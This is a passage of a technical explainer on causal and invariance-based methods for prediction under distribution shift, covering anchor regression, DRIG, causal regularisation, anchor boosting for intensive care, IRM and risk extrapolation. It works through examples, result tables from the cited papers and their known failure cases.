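The true causal weight has the same error under every shift, but the model with γ = 5 has lower error until the shift exceeds 3.46. A finite γ is therefore the better choice when moderate shifts are expected, even if the causal weight is known.

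Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same result for linear structural causal models in general. The penalised loss equals the largest error that a shift can cause if it moves the variables in a direction the anchors moved them during training and its square is at most γ times the mean square of the training shifts. The penalty does not protect the model against shifts in other directions.

If the anchor also affects the target or a hidden confounder directly, the limit is no longer causal, but the guarantee still holds. In a second example, the shift acts on the hidden variable, and the true causal weight has a higher error than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every shift size.

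### Differences in variance

A large disturbance can leave the mean residual unchanged. For example, adding mean-zero noise to X2 in one environment keeps the mean residual at zero in both environments, whatever the weights are. The anchor penalty is then zero, and anchor regression reduces to least squares for every γ.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, address this with a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients). It compares the mean squared errors of the environments, which also respond to changes in variance:

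lowest error in any environment + γ · Σ (weight of e) · (error in e − lowest error)

The environment weights add up to 1 and are equal by default. Setting γ = 0 gives least squares on the environment with the lowest error, and γ = 1 gives least squares on the pooled data. If the environments differ only in their means and one of them is unshifted, DRIG is the same as anchor regression.

DRIG's guarantee requires a linear system and a reference environment, normally the observational one, in which the variables have the smallest second moments (average squares and products) in every direction. DRIG then minimises the worst error over all disturbances whose second moments exceed those of the reference environment by at most γ times the average excess seen in training. With two environments, DRIG can protect against disturbances in every direction if the second environment disturbed all the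 variables, whereas anchor regression can protect against disturbances in at most two directions.

In one example from Shen and colleagues, a single feature has a causal weight of 2, and a hidden confounder makes least squares overestimate that weight. The second training environment adds a random shift to the feature, with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The next table gives the errors with no shift and with a shift whose mean square is ten times that of the training shift.

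| Method | Weight | Error, no shift | Error, large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference environment | 2.50 | 0.75 | 3.88 |
| Least squares, pooled data | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 2.24 | 0.82 | 1.51 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| Causal weight | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Variance accounts for 1 of the shift's mean square of 1.25, so anchor regression gains much less than DRIG from the same γ. When the shifts also affect Y, the causal weight's error is no longer constant, and Shen and colleagues find that DRIG has a clear advantage.

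With two environments and γ → ∞, DRIG becomes an older method, *Causal Dantzig* (2017), by Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen. Least squares chooses weights that make the residual uncorrelated with every feature. The causal weights usually fail this test, because a hidden confounder or an effect of the target leaves some correlation between the residual and the features. But if the environments differ only by shifts on the features, that correlation is the same in both. Causal Dantzig therefore looks for weights at which the two correlations are equal, and solves

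(difference in the features' second moments) · b = difference in the features' products with Y

When there are many features, a regularised version looks for small weights that solve these equations approximately.

Kania and Wit (2022) combine this idea with least squares. Their causal regularisation minimises the pooled error plus a penalty on the difference in error between an observational and a shifted environment. As the penalty increases, the model moves from least squares towards causal Dantzig, and its error becomes higher on the pooled data but more stable across environments. Like DRIG, the method assumes a linear system and an observational reference environment.

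### An estimator for any two environments

Real data often lack a clean observational environment. For example, two hospitals may both have unusual policies, with neither more variable than the other in every respect. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) extends Kania and Wit's method to any two environments with finite second moments. The predictor must be linear in its weights, but the system need not be linear or even causal.

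The error of a linear model in environment e depends on the data only through averages of squares and products. Let G_e be the matrix of average products of the features with one another and Z_e the list of their average products with the target. Write R₁(b) and R₂(b) for the errors in the two environments. The pooled risk and the risk difference are

R₊(b) = R₁(b) + R₂(b) and R_Δ(b) = R₁(b) − R₂(b)

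and G₊, G_Δ, Z₊ and Z_Δ are the corresponding sums and differences. The risk difference is flat at any b* that solves G_Δ · b* = Z_Δ, which is the causal Dantzig equation again.

Without a reference environment, this flat point may be a saddle, like a mountain pass. Minimising R_Δ would then reward a model for having an enormous error in the second environment. Berarducci and colleagues solve this by splitting G_Δ into its eigenvalues and eigenvectors and replacing each negative eigenvalue with its absolute value. Calling the result G_Δ⁺, they define the convexified risk difference

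R_Δ⁺(b) = (b − b*)ᵀ · G_Δ⁺ · (b − b*)

which is never negative and is zero at b*. The estimator minimises

½ R₊(b) + (γ/2) · R_Δ⁺(b)

and has the closed form

b_γ = (G₊ + γ G_Δ⁺)⁻¹ · (Z₊ + γ G_Δ⁺ b*)

It equals pooled least squares at γ = 0 and approaches b* as γ grows. Here, γ = 0 corresponds to γ = 1 in anchor regression and DRIG.

This loss, ½ R₊ + (γ/2) R_Δ⁺, is also the largest error that a linear model can have over a class of distributions. Berarducci and colleagues define the class by an upper limit on the matrix of second moments of the features and target. The limit is half the sum of the two training matrices plus γ/2 times a convexified version of their difference. A linear model's error cannot decrease when the matrix increases, so the error is largest at the limit, and a Gaussian distribution with that matrix attains it.

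The result needs hardly any assumptions because the class is defined by the data rather than by a list of interventions. The class may therefore not include the interventions a user is worried about.

Two conditions connect the limit b* to causes:

- The average of Y given its direct causes is the same linear function in every environment.
- At the causal weights, the average product of each feature with the residual is the same in every environment.

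If both hold and the environments differ enough for G_Δ to be invertible, b* equals the causal weights. The published proof uses only the second condition and invertibility. A hidden confounder usually breaks the first condition, because the average of Y given X then also reflects what X reveals about the confounder. Shifts on the features still satisfy the second condition, so b* still recovers the weights in the target's equation.

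### The three-variable example with two training settings

Suppose half the training examples come from normal operation of the chain X1 → Y → X2 and half from a second setting. In the second setting, an intervention either adds independent random shifts with mean zero and variance 1 to some variables, or sets X2 at random with its original variance of 3. The mean residual is zero in both settings, so an anchor that records the setting has no effect.

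| Change in the second setting | Anchor regression, any γ | Limit of Berarducci and colleagues' estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts on X1 and X2 | (0.60, 0.40) | (1, 0) |
| Shifts on X1 only | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Shifts on Y only | (0.40, 0.60) | (0, 1) |
| X2 set at random | (0.91, 0.18) | (2, 0) |

Each pair gives the weights on X1 and X2.

In the first row, the penalty finds the causal predictor without anyone specifying which feature is the cause. The causal predictor's residual is N. The average product of N and X2 is 1 in both settings because a shift on X2 does not remove N from X2, so the second condition holds. For finite γ, the weight on X2 is 2/(5 + γ), and X1 gets the rest. DRIG with equal environment weights gives the same results if its γ is larger by 1.

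Data augmentation that adds noise of variance (1 + γ)/2 to X2 produces the same weights, but the penalty identifies from the data which feature to distrust.

When only X1 shifts, least squares is already stable, so the penalty changes nothing and gives no protection against a later intervention on X2. When only Y shifts, the limiting predictor uses only X2, the effect. This works well for the shifts seen in training, because the error stays at 1.0 however far Y moves, while the causal predictor's error grows without limit.

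The last row is a failure. A hard intervention cuts the link from Y to X2, so the average product of X2 with the causal predictor's residual is 1 in normal operation and 0 under the intervention. The second condition no longer holds. The equation G_Δ · b* = Z_Δ becomes

b2 = 0 and b1 = 2

and the estimator moves past the causal weight of 1 on X1.

| Second setting | γ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error, observational | Error, X2 at random |
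|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts on X1 and X2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.64 |
| Shifts on X1 and X2 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| Shifts on X1 and X2 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Shifts on X1 and X2 | ∞ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X2 set at random | 0 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| X2 set at random | 1 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| X2 set at random | 10 | 1.83 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
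| X2 set at random | ∞ | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the lower half of the table, the penalty makes the two errors equal, but both are 2.0, no better than always guessing zero. A very small penalty helps slightly, lowering the error under the intervention to about 1.07 at best.

This is consistent with the worst-case result. For large γ, the class contains distributions in which any additional variation in X1 comes with twice as much variation in Y. The weights (2, 0) are right for those distributions, but no intervention on X1 or X2 can produce such distributions, because a unit change in X1 changes Y by one unit.

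DRIG's original loss, which compares the errors themselves, works under this hard intervention where using the flat point of their difference fails, even though DRIG's guarantee does not apply. With two equally weighted environments and γ = 2, the loss equals the larger of the two errors. No model can have an error below 1.0 under the hard intervention, and the causal predictor has an error of exactly 1.0 in both settings, so it is the best model for γ = 2 and every larger value.

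Berarducci and colleagues simulate the same chain, but only with shifts. In one simulation, the first environment shifts X1 by a random amount with mean 3 and the second shifts X2 by one with mean 1, both with variance 1. Neither environment is a suitable reference, yet their estimator approaches (1, 0). The environment means now differ, so anchor regression has something to work with, but it obtains a single equation:

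3·b1 + 2·b2 = 3

The causal weights satisfy this equation, and so do infinitely many others. Of these, anchor regression picks the weights with the lowest pooled error, which are (0.82, 0.27) if the environments are equally large. If only X2 had shifted, one equation would have been enough to set b2 to zero.

Their cross-validation method picks the γ with the smallest convexified risk difference on held-out data. This difference measures how close the weights are to b*, not how well they predict, so with plenty of data the method favours a large γ whether or not b* is a good model. In both simulations of the chain it chose 30, the largest value available. Under the hard intervention it would move the weights towards (2, 0).

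### A test on 417 unseen gene perturbations

Berarducci and colleagues also tested their estimator on a public data set of human retinal cells. Biologists had perturbed one gene at a time and then measured the activity of many genes in each cell. The test used ten highly active genes, one as the target and nine as features.

The first training environment had 11,485 unperturbed cells. The second pooled 1,120 cells in which the biologists had perturbed one of four feature genes. Berarducci and colleagues fitted least squares and their own estimator, then compared the two models' errors on 417 perturbations absent from the training data.

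| Training cells | Chosen γ | Perturbations on which least squares had the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| 11,485 and 1,120 | 1.93 | 75.3% |
| 100 and 100 | 0.28 | 22.8% |

With all the cells, least squares usually predicted better than the penalised model, but mostly by small margins. When the penalised model did better, the margin was sometimes much larger, especially where errors were large. With 100 cells from each environment, the penalised model did better on most perturbations, and its largest gains were again where least squares did worst.

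A method that minimises a worst case should be judged mainly on large errors, so losing narrowly on 75% of the perturbations is not in itself a failure. Berarducci and colleagues explain that least squares is already precise when there are many cells, and many of the test perturbations resemble the training data. By their approximate classification, 121 of the 417 perturbations fall within the class for γ = 0 and another 77 within the class for the chosen γ. The guarantee does not cover the remaining 219, which are more than half of the total.

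The result for small samples is harder to interpret. It appears to come from one random selection of 200 cells. If so, all 417 comparisons involve the same two fitted models, and another selection could change the percentage considerably. The comparison also omits ridge regression, which would help show whether the benefit came from the differences between environments or from regularisation in general.

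### A test of causal discovery in a light tunnel

The second experiment tested whether the penalty helps identify causes. The data come from a "causal chamber", a physical device built for testing causal methods. It is a tunnel with a coloured light source, polarising filters, small LEDs and light sensors, and its causal graph is known. The target is the infrared intensity at one sensor. Five of the 17 features are direct causes: the red, green and blue settings of the light source and the brightness of two LEDs next to the sensor.

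The 53 environments, with 1,000 observations each, form 1,378 pairs. For each pair, Berarducci and colleagues fitted a model with three terms per feature to represent curves, and used a statistical test to decide which features mattered. Cross-validation chose γ = 0, which is least squares, in 521 pairs. The averages below are for the other 857.

| Measure | Least squares | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
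| Direct causes identified | 64.7% | 63.7% |
| Other features correctly excluded | 64.1% | 68.1% |
| Share of selected features that are direct causes | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| F1 score | 0.518 | 0.535 |

The penalty wrongly selected about 3.8 of the 12 non-causal features on average, compared with 4.3 for least squares. It found 3.19 of the five causes, compared with 3.23. Berarducci and colleagues report that the reduction in wrongly selected features is highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻¹²). However, their test treats the pairs as independent when each environment appears in up to 52 of them, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

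None of the features in this experiment is an effect of the target, so least squares can't make the mistake it makes in the three-variable example. Berarducci and colleagues attribute the small difference to this. An experiment with a sensor that responds to the target would be more informative, particularly if it compared shifts with hard interventions.

### Anchor boosting

A linear model may be too simple for medical data, where many analysts prefer boosted trees. Boosting builds a model from a long series of small trees, each of which corrects some of the remaining error. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, combine it with the anchor penalty. If f is the current prediction, the loss is

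½ Σ (y − f)² + ½ (γ − 1) · Σ (number of examples in e) · (mean residual in e)²

where the first sum covers the examples and the second the environments.

Ordinary boosting fits the next tree to the residuals. Anchor boosting fits it to

residual + (γ − 1) · (mean residual in the example's environment)

For instance, suppose γ = 5, a patient's residual is −0.1 and the mean residual at that patient's hospital is +0.2. The next tree is trained to predict −0.1 + 4 · 0.2 = 0.7 for this patient. The hospital's average error outweighs the patient's own, so the fitting algorithm searches for splits that separate the hospitals with positive mean residuals from the others.

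After choosing the tree's splits, the algorithm recalculates the leaf values. In ordinary boosting, each leaf can take the average residual of its own examples. Here the leaves affect one another, because patients from one hospital fall into different leaves and together determine the hospital's mean residual. The algorithm therefore solves for all the leaf values at once, which exactly minimises the loss for that tree. It then adds a tenth of the tree's output to the prediction and repeats. Londschien and colleagues found this joint step crucial for large γ, and an earlier proposal for anchor boosting lacked it.

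For yes-or-no outcomes, the negative log-likelihood replaces the squared error, and the derivative of the log-likelihood replaces the residual. The method uses a probit model, which converts scores to probabilities through the normal distribution, because the penalised loss is then convex, unlike with the more common logistic model.

The worst-case guarantee for linear models does not apply to boosted trees. Londschien and colleagues argue from the linear case that similar mean residuals across environments should make a model more robust, and add that trees degrade less on unfamiliar inputs. A tree's prediction stays constant outside the range of the training data, while a linear model's can grow indefinitely.

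Anchor boosting also has the same blind spot as anchor regression. In the three-variable example with mean-zero interventions, it reduces to ordinary boosting.

The two invented hospitals from the pneumonia section, where 7.5% and 27.5% of asthmatic patients die, show a different limitation. Suppose that asthmatic patients make up 10% of patients in both, and that the hospitals are otherwise identical. In a model that uses only asthma, the hospitals' mean residuals differ by two percentage points whatever the weight on asthma, so the anchor penalty does not change that weight.

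The estimator of Berarducci and colleagues also fails here. The features have the same distribution in both hospitals, so G_Δ is zero while Z_Δ is not, and the equation for b* has no solution. Both methods need the feature distribution to differ between environments, but here only the relationship between asthma and death differs.

### Results in intensive care

Londschien and colleagues tested linear anchor regression and anchor boosting on nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients. They predicted two blood measurements, creatinine 24 hours ahead and lactate 4 hours ahead, and two related emergencies, acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within 8 hours.

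They used six of the databases as the core and tested on each one after training on the other five. They reserved three others for testing because they expected these to be very different. One covers a children's hospital, another covers only patients with suspected infections, and the third has sparser records. The anchor was the name of the database.

The improvements were small and did not occur on every database. For creatinine, anchor boosting lowered the squared error by about 1% on four databases and by about 3% on the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression lowered it by roughly 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital. For kidney injury, anchor boosting improved a standard accuracy measure for rare events by about 1% on some databases and 4% on the children's hospital.

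A 1% gain may matter more than it seems. Londschien and colleagues judged its value by training models on patients from the test database alone and counting how many patients these models needed to match the anchor model. In several cases the best γ about doubled this number, so the penalty helped about as much as doubling a small local data set. The largest relative gains came where the training data had been least useful, which is where a method designed for large shifts should help most.

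These gains are for favourable values of γ, and a hospital without test data would have to choose γ in advance. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and picked the γ that did best on average. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too low for the three unusual ones. In theory γ should match the expected size of the shift, but they found that the best value also depends on other regularisation. In the linear model, increasing the usual ridge or lasso penalty tenfold reduced the best γ by about a factor of ten, and they know of no explanation for this.

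The theory also assumes that nothing else in the system affects the anchor. Londschien and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by anchoring on diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay. The penalty still improved lactate predictions on some databases. This is encouraging for hospitals without a suitable anchor, but it also means the improvements are not strong evidence for the causal explanation of why the method works.

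Local data may be a better remedy where a hospital can get them. Londschien and colleagues also adapted the trained trees to a new hospital by keeping the splits and updating the leaf values with data from local patients. The original model performed best with very few local patients, the adapted model with more, and a model trained only on local data with more still. For five of the six core databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. For creatinine and lactate at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100.

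## Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation

Anchor regression and its relatives compare simple averages between environments, and their guarantees cover linear predictors. Two later penalties work with any neural network if each training example has an environment label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a model if rescaling its predictions would lower its error in some environment. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises a model if its average loss (its risk) differs between environments. Both build on a statistical method for finding causes.

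### Invariant causal prediction

As explained in the first section, the relationship between a target and its direct causes stays the same in every environment unless somebody intervenes on the target. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) therefore searched for a target's causes by looking for sets of features whose relationship to the target is the same in every environment.

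Their method tests each subset of the features to see whether a single linear model fits all the environments, with errors that are independent of the chosen features and have the same distribution in every environment. Several subsets may pass. The method reports only the features that appear in all of them, which limits the probability of naming a false cause. The user doesn't need to know which variables the interventions affected.

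In the three-variable example, suppose one environment is normal operation and in the other somebody sets X2 at random. The subset {X1} passes because the error is N in both environments. Both subsets that contain X2 fail because X2 no longer depends on Y in the second environment. The empty subset also passes, since setting X2 doesn't affect Y. The two passing subsets have no feature in common, so the method identifies no cause. If somebody also intervened on X1, the distribution of Y would change, so the empty subset would fail and the method would return X1.

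Such caution is useful in science but less so for prediction, which requires a model even when the evidence is incomplete. The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30 features. The approach hardly makes sense for images, because no single pixel causes the label.

### From invariance to IRMv1

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) has a neural network learn the features instead of choosing them from a list. The paper's example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows is strong but varies between countries, so the network should ignore it.

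Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. A representation is invariant if the same w is the best classifier in every environment. For squared error, this means the average of Y for a given value of Φ is the same in all environments. IRM picks the model with the lowest total error among those with an invariant representation.

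This problem is very hard to solve exactly, because each candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues simplified it in four steps.

1. They replaced the strict requirement with a penalty for how far w is from the best classifier in each environment.
2. The obvious measure, the distance between w and the best weights, fails. As the representation reduces its use of X2 towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight, and the penalty jumps at the very point where it should vanish. They therefore measured the slope of the error with respect to w, which is zero when w is the best choice.
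3. Multiplying Φ by a constant and dividing w by it leaves the predictions the same but changes the penalty, so a network could cheat by shrinking Φ. Fixing w prevents this.
4. For linear classifiers, a single number is enough, so they set w = 1 and let Φ produce the whole prediction f.

The result is IRMv1, which minimises

Σ Rₑ(f) + λ · Σ (slope of Rₑ(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

where Rₑ is the risk in environment e and both sums run over the training environments. With squared error the slope is 2·E[f·(f − Y)], so the penalty is zero if

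E[f²] = E[f·Y] in every environment

In other words, no environment has a constant factor that would improve the predictions.

### Penalising differences in risk

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty. Their V-REx minimises

Σ Rₑ(f) + β · (variance of the risks Rₑ across environments)

With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the risks. V-REx may raise the risk in the easier environment to make the risks equal, which can stop the model from relying on a feature that helps more in one environment than in the other.

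Risk extrapolation (REx) is based on the idea that future shifts may resemble the training shifts but be larger. One version, MM-REx, minimises the largest weighted combination of the training risks, with weights that add up to 1 but may include negative values. With two environments, a negative weight extends the line between them past its ends.

Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear system with squared error, a model with equal risk under three different hard interventions on each feature must have the causal weights. We can see why in the three-variable example. Under do(X2 = x), the risk is (1 − b1)² + 1 + b2²·x², where b1 and b2 are the weights on X1 and X2. This is the same for different sizes of x only if b2 is zero. The theorem assumes that the features include every cause of Y and that the noise in Y never changes. It also requires 30 separate interventions for ten features,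 more than most data sets contain.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, penalised the square root of the variance instead of the variance itself, and gave a theory for choosing the penalty's weight.

### The three-variable example under a hard intervention

In the previous section, the estimator of Berarducci and colleagues failed when the second environment set X2 at random with its old variance of 3. We can put both new penalties through the same test, with the two environments equally large. The risks are

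normal operation: (1 − b1 − b2)² + (1 − b2)² + b2²

X2 at random: (1 − b1)² + 1 + 3·b2²

and subtracting the first from the second gives

risk difference = 2·b2·(2 − b1)

This difference is zero if b2 = 0 or b1 = 2. Of all these points, the causal predictor (1, 0) has the lowest total risk, so V-REx approaches it as β grows, rather than (2, 0), where the earlier estimator ended up.

As with DRIG, this holds for any variance of the new X2, because the causal predictor has the lowest possible risk under the intervention.

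For IRMv1, the condition E[f²] = E[f·Y] becomes

normal operation: b1² + 2·b1·b2 + 3·b2² = b1 + 2·b2

X2 at random: b1² + 3·b2² = b1

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2·b2·(b1 − 1) = 0. If b2 = 0, then b1 must be 0 or 1. If b1 = 1, the second equation gives b2 = 0. The penalty therefore vanishes only at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and (1, 0) is chosen because it has the lower risk.

| Penalty | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error, observational | Error, X2 at random |
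|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| V-REx, β = 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| V-REx, β = 10 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| V-REx, β = 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| IRMv1, λ = 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

IRMv1 approaches the causal predictor slowly, because a small change in b1 can offset a small b2 and keep the penalty close to zero. Xie and colleagues' square-root version reaches exactly (1, 0) when its penalty weight is at least 2, because the penalty has a corner at b2 = 0.

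IRMv1's success here also depends on the variance that happened to be chosen for X2. If the intervention sets X2 at random with a variance of 2 instead of 3, the two equations have another solution, at about (0.89, 0.22). Its errors of 0.67 and 1.11 add up to less than the causal predictor's 1.0 and 1.0, so it has a lower IRMv1 objective however large λ is. The same happens for any new variance between 1 and 3.

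With Gaussian variables, even the exact version of IRM accepts this model, because the average of Y for a given prediction is the same in both environments. A third environment, in which X2 has a third variance, would rule it out. This agrees with the main theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, which covers linear models and requires at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features in the representation. Here d = 2 and r = 1, so three environments are needed.

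### When the noise in the target changes

V-REx compares total risks, which include noise that no model can predict. Suppose the second environment doubles the variance of N as well as setting X2 at random with variance 3. The causal predictor's risks are now 1.0 and 2.0, and V-REx penalises the difference. As β grows, its solution moves to about (0.68, −0.38), where both risks are 2.53. In normal operation, always guessing zero would give a lower risk of 2.0.

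The extra noise does not change IRMv1's solution for any λ. It is unrelated to the features in that environment, so it changes neither E[f²] nor E[f·Y] and adds the same constant to every model's risk.

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce IRM with the same chain, X1 → Y → X2, but the variances of X1 and of N, the noise in Y, are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other. Because the noise in Y changes, invariant causal prediction rejects even the correct subset. The IRMv1 penalty again vanishes only at (0, 0) and (1, 0). V-REx favours the wrong model, because the only one with equal risks uses X2 alone, with a weight of 1. Its error is 1.0 in both environments, but an intervention on X2 can make that error arbitrarily large.

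Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their tests on simulated linear systems, REx handled hidden confounders and features that mix causes and effects, but did poorly when the noise in Y varied between environments. It would probably also do poorly in medicine if outcomes are harder to predict in one hospital than in another.

V-REx can help when only the distribution of the inputs changes. Every predictor that uses all the inputs is then already invariant, so IRM has nothing to correct. But a small model may still fit a rare group badly, and V-REx's penalty on unequal risks forces it to fit that group better.

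### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of both penalties is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flip it at random 25% of the time. They then colour each image red or green to match the resulting label, except in 10% of the images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

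The shape of the digit therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments but 10% in the test environment. Colour is an effect of the label, and the environments differ in the mechanism that produces it.

The table combines the results of Arjovsky and colleagues with those of Krueger and colleagues, in per cent.

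| Model | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Lowest worst-case risk in training | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

Minimising the worst training risk hardly helps, because colour predicts the label more reliably than shape even in the worse training environment. Networks trained with either the invariant risk minimisation or the risk extrapolation penalty perform nearly as well as the network trained without colour.

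A short calculation shows why a penalty on differences suits this problem so well. The three environments differ only in how often the colour matches the label, and the error of any fixed classifier changes in proportion to that share. From 80% to the test environment's 10% is seven times as far as from 90% to 80%, so

test error = error at 80% + 7 · (error at 80% − error at 90%)

For a classifier that uses only colour, this gives an error of 20% + 7 · 10% = 90%. Each percentage point of difference between the training errors adds seven points to the test error. The test environment thus exaggerates the difference between the training environments, as REx assumes. Outside a benchmark, shifts may go in a direction that is absent from the training data.

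Krueger and colleagues note that both penalties were tuned partly on the test set. In the DomainBed benchmark suite, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52% on Coloured MNIST when tuned on the training environments alone, the most common of several options. The 2019 experiment therefore shows that a good penalty setting exists, but not that a user could find it without test data.

They also made three harder versions, in which the training environments differed in the mix of classes, digits or shades as well. V-REx beat IRM in all three. With the strongest imbalances, they tried 340 random settings for each version. V-REx did better than chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials, and IRM never did, so V-REx's advantage depended on finding rare settings.

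### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model with two groups of hidden features. The invariant features have the same relationship to a yes-or-no label in every environment, while the environmental features have averages that depend on both the label and the environment. The input is a function of all these features, just as an image depends on both the objects in it and the lighting. The analysis assumes unlimited training data, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

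Suppose that function is linear. If there are more environments than environmental features, a linear model that satisfies IRM uses only the invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are as many environments as environmental features, or fewer, the best solution uses some of the environmental features.

For example, suppose there are two training environments and two environmental features, each with variance 1. The features average (2, 1) for positive cases in one environment and (1, 2) in the other, with the signs reversed for negative cases. Each feature's average changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 for positive cases in both, so a model can use the sum and satisfy IRM perfectly. In a new environment where positive cases average (−1, −1), the sum averages −2 for them, and the model would usually predict the wrong class. If the sum had a different average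 for positive cases in a third training environment, no combination of the two features would be stable across all three.

A model with this combination also has a lower training risk than one with only the invariant features, because it uses more information, so IRM selects it over the invariant model. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that, under some further conditions, a model that uses only environmental features can satisfy the IRM constraint and still have a lower training risk than the invariant one. The number of environmental features in photographs is probably far larger than the number of training environments available.

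Arjovsky and colleagues had called their own count pessimistic and observed that two environments are often enough in practice, as in Coloured MNIST. This fits the theory, because colour is the only misleading feature in that dataset. But someone who doesn't know how many misleading features their data contain can't assume that two environments will be enough.

#### The non-linear objection

When the function is not linear, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the invariant features near the training data, like the ideal model, but behaves like ERM everywhere else. They prove that the ERM-like behaviour adds very little to the IRM penalty, because almost no training examples fall in the region where it occurs, and their share shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. In one version of the construction with 100 such features, the share is at most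 about four in a million.

Almost all the data from a new environment can fall in the second region. With two training environments, the theorem implies that the model makes the same predictions as ERM on about 98% of the new data if the average of each environmental feature differs from its training averages by roughly 3.4 standard deviations. If the relationship between these features and the label has also reversed strongly enough, the model is wrong more than 95% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive similar results for V-REx and other alternatives, and conclude that none of them fundamentally improves on ERM in this setting.

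The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training finds it. A network would have to learn two rules and the boundary between them from a handful of examples, and ordinary networks may well extend the first rule instead. The argument also applies to any objective that depends only on the training data, because no such objective constrains a flexible model in regions without data. Still, the theorem shows that a low IRM penalty is not evidence of safe behaviour far from the training environments.

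Later work has mostly accepted this. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the original guarantee requires both the representation and the classifier to be linear, and takes a more explicitly causal approach to the general case. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance* (2023) also starts from the observation that closing the gaps between known environments does not guarantee success in unknown ones.

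### Models that pass the IRMv1 test without being invariant

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) left open whether some models could satisfy the simplified penalty without being invariant. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found such models in a two-bit version of Coloured MNIST. The label Y is +1 or −1. The shape bit differs from Y in the same share of cases in every environment, while the share for the colour bit depends on the environment.

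With the original shares, IRMv1 works as intended, given unlimited data and a large λ. It fails when shape is the better feature. Suppose shape is wrong 10% of the time, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test. The losses are half the mean squared error.

| Model | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test |
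|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always guess 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and its reliance grows with λ. Its model predicts about 0.96 when both bits are +1, and 0.29 when the shape is +1 and the colour −1. In the first training environment, the averages of Y in these two cases are 0.95 and 0.38. In the test environment they are 0 and 0.98, so the first prediction is far too high and the second far too low. But the two errors cancel in E[f·(f − Y)]. Multiplying the predictions by a constant would therefore not improve them, so the penalty is zero even in the test environment. Under exact IRM, the classifier can correct the two predictions separately, which rules this model out.

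Adding training environments does not solve the problem, because the model passes in every environment where shape is wrong 10% of the time. It loses its advantage over the invariant model only if colour is wrong, on average, in more than about 28% of training cases.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with neural networks on Coloured MNIST images. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original version. On the new version, the two had about the same test loss, although the theory had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse. IRMv1 fell behind ERM more visibly in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

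#### Exact invariance has problems too

Kamath and colleagues also describe a case with two invariant models. One has the same loss in every environment, while the other's loss varies. If the second model's loss is lower in all the training environments, IRM selects it, although its worst-case loss is higher. The difference in their example is small, at most 0.03 on a loss of 0.47.

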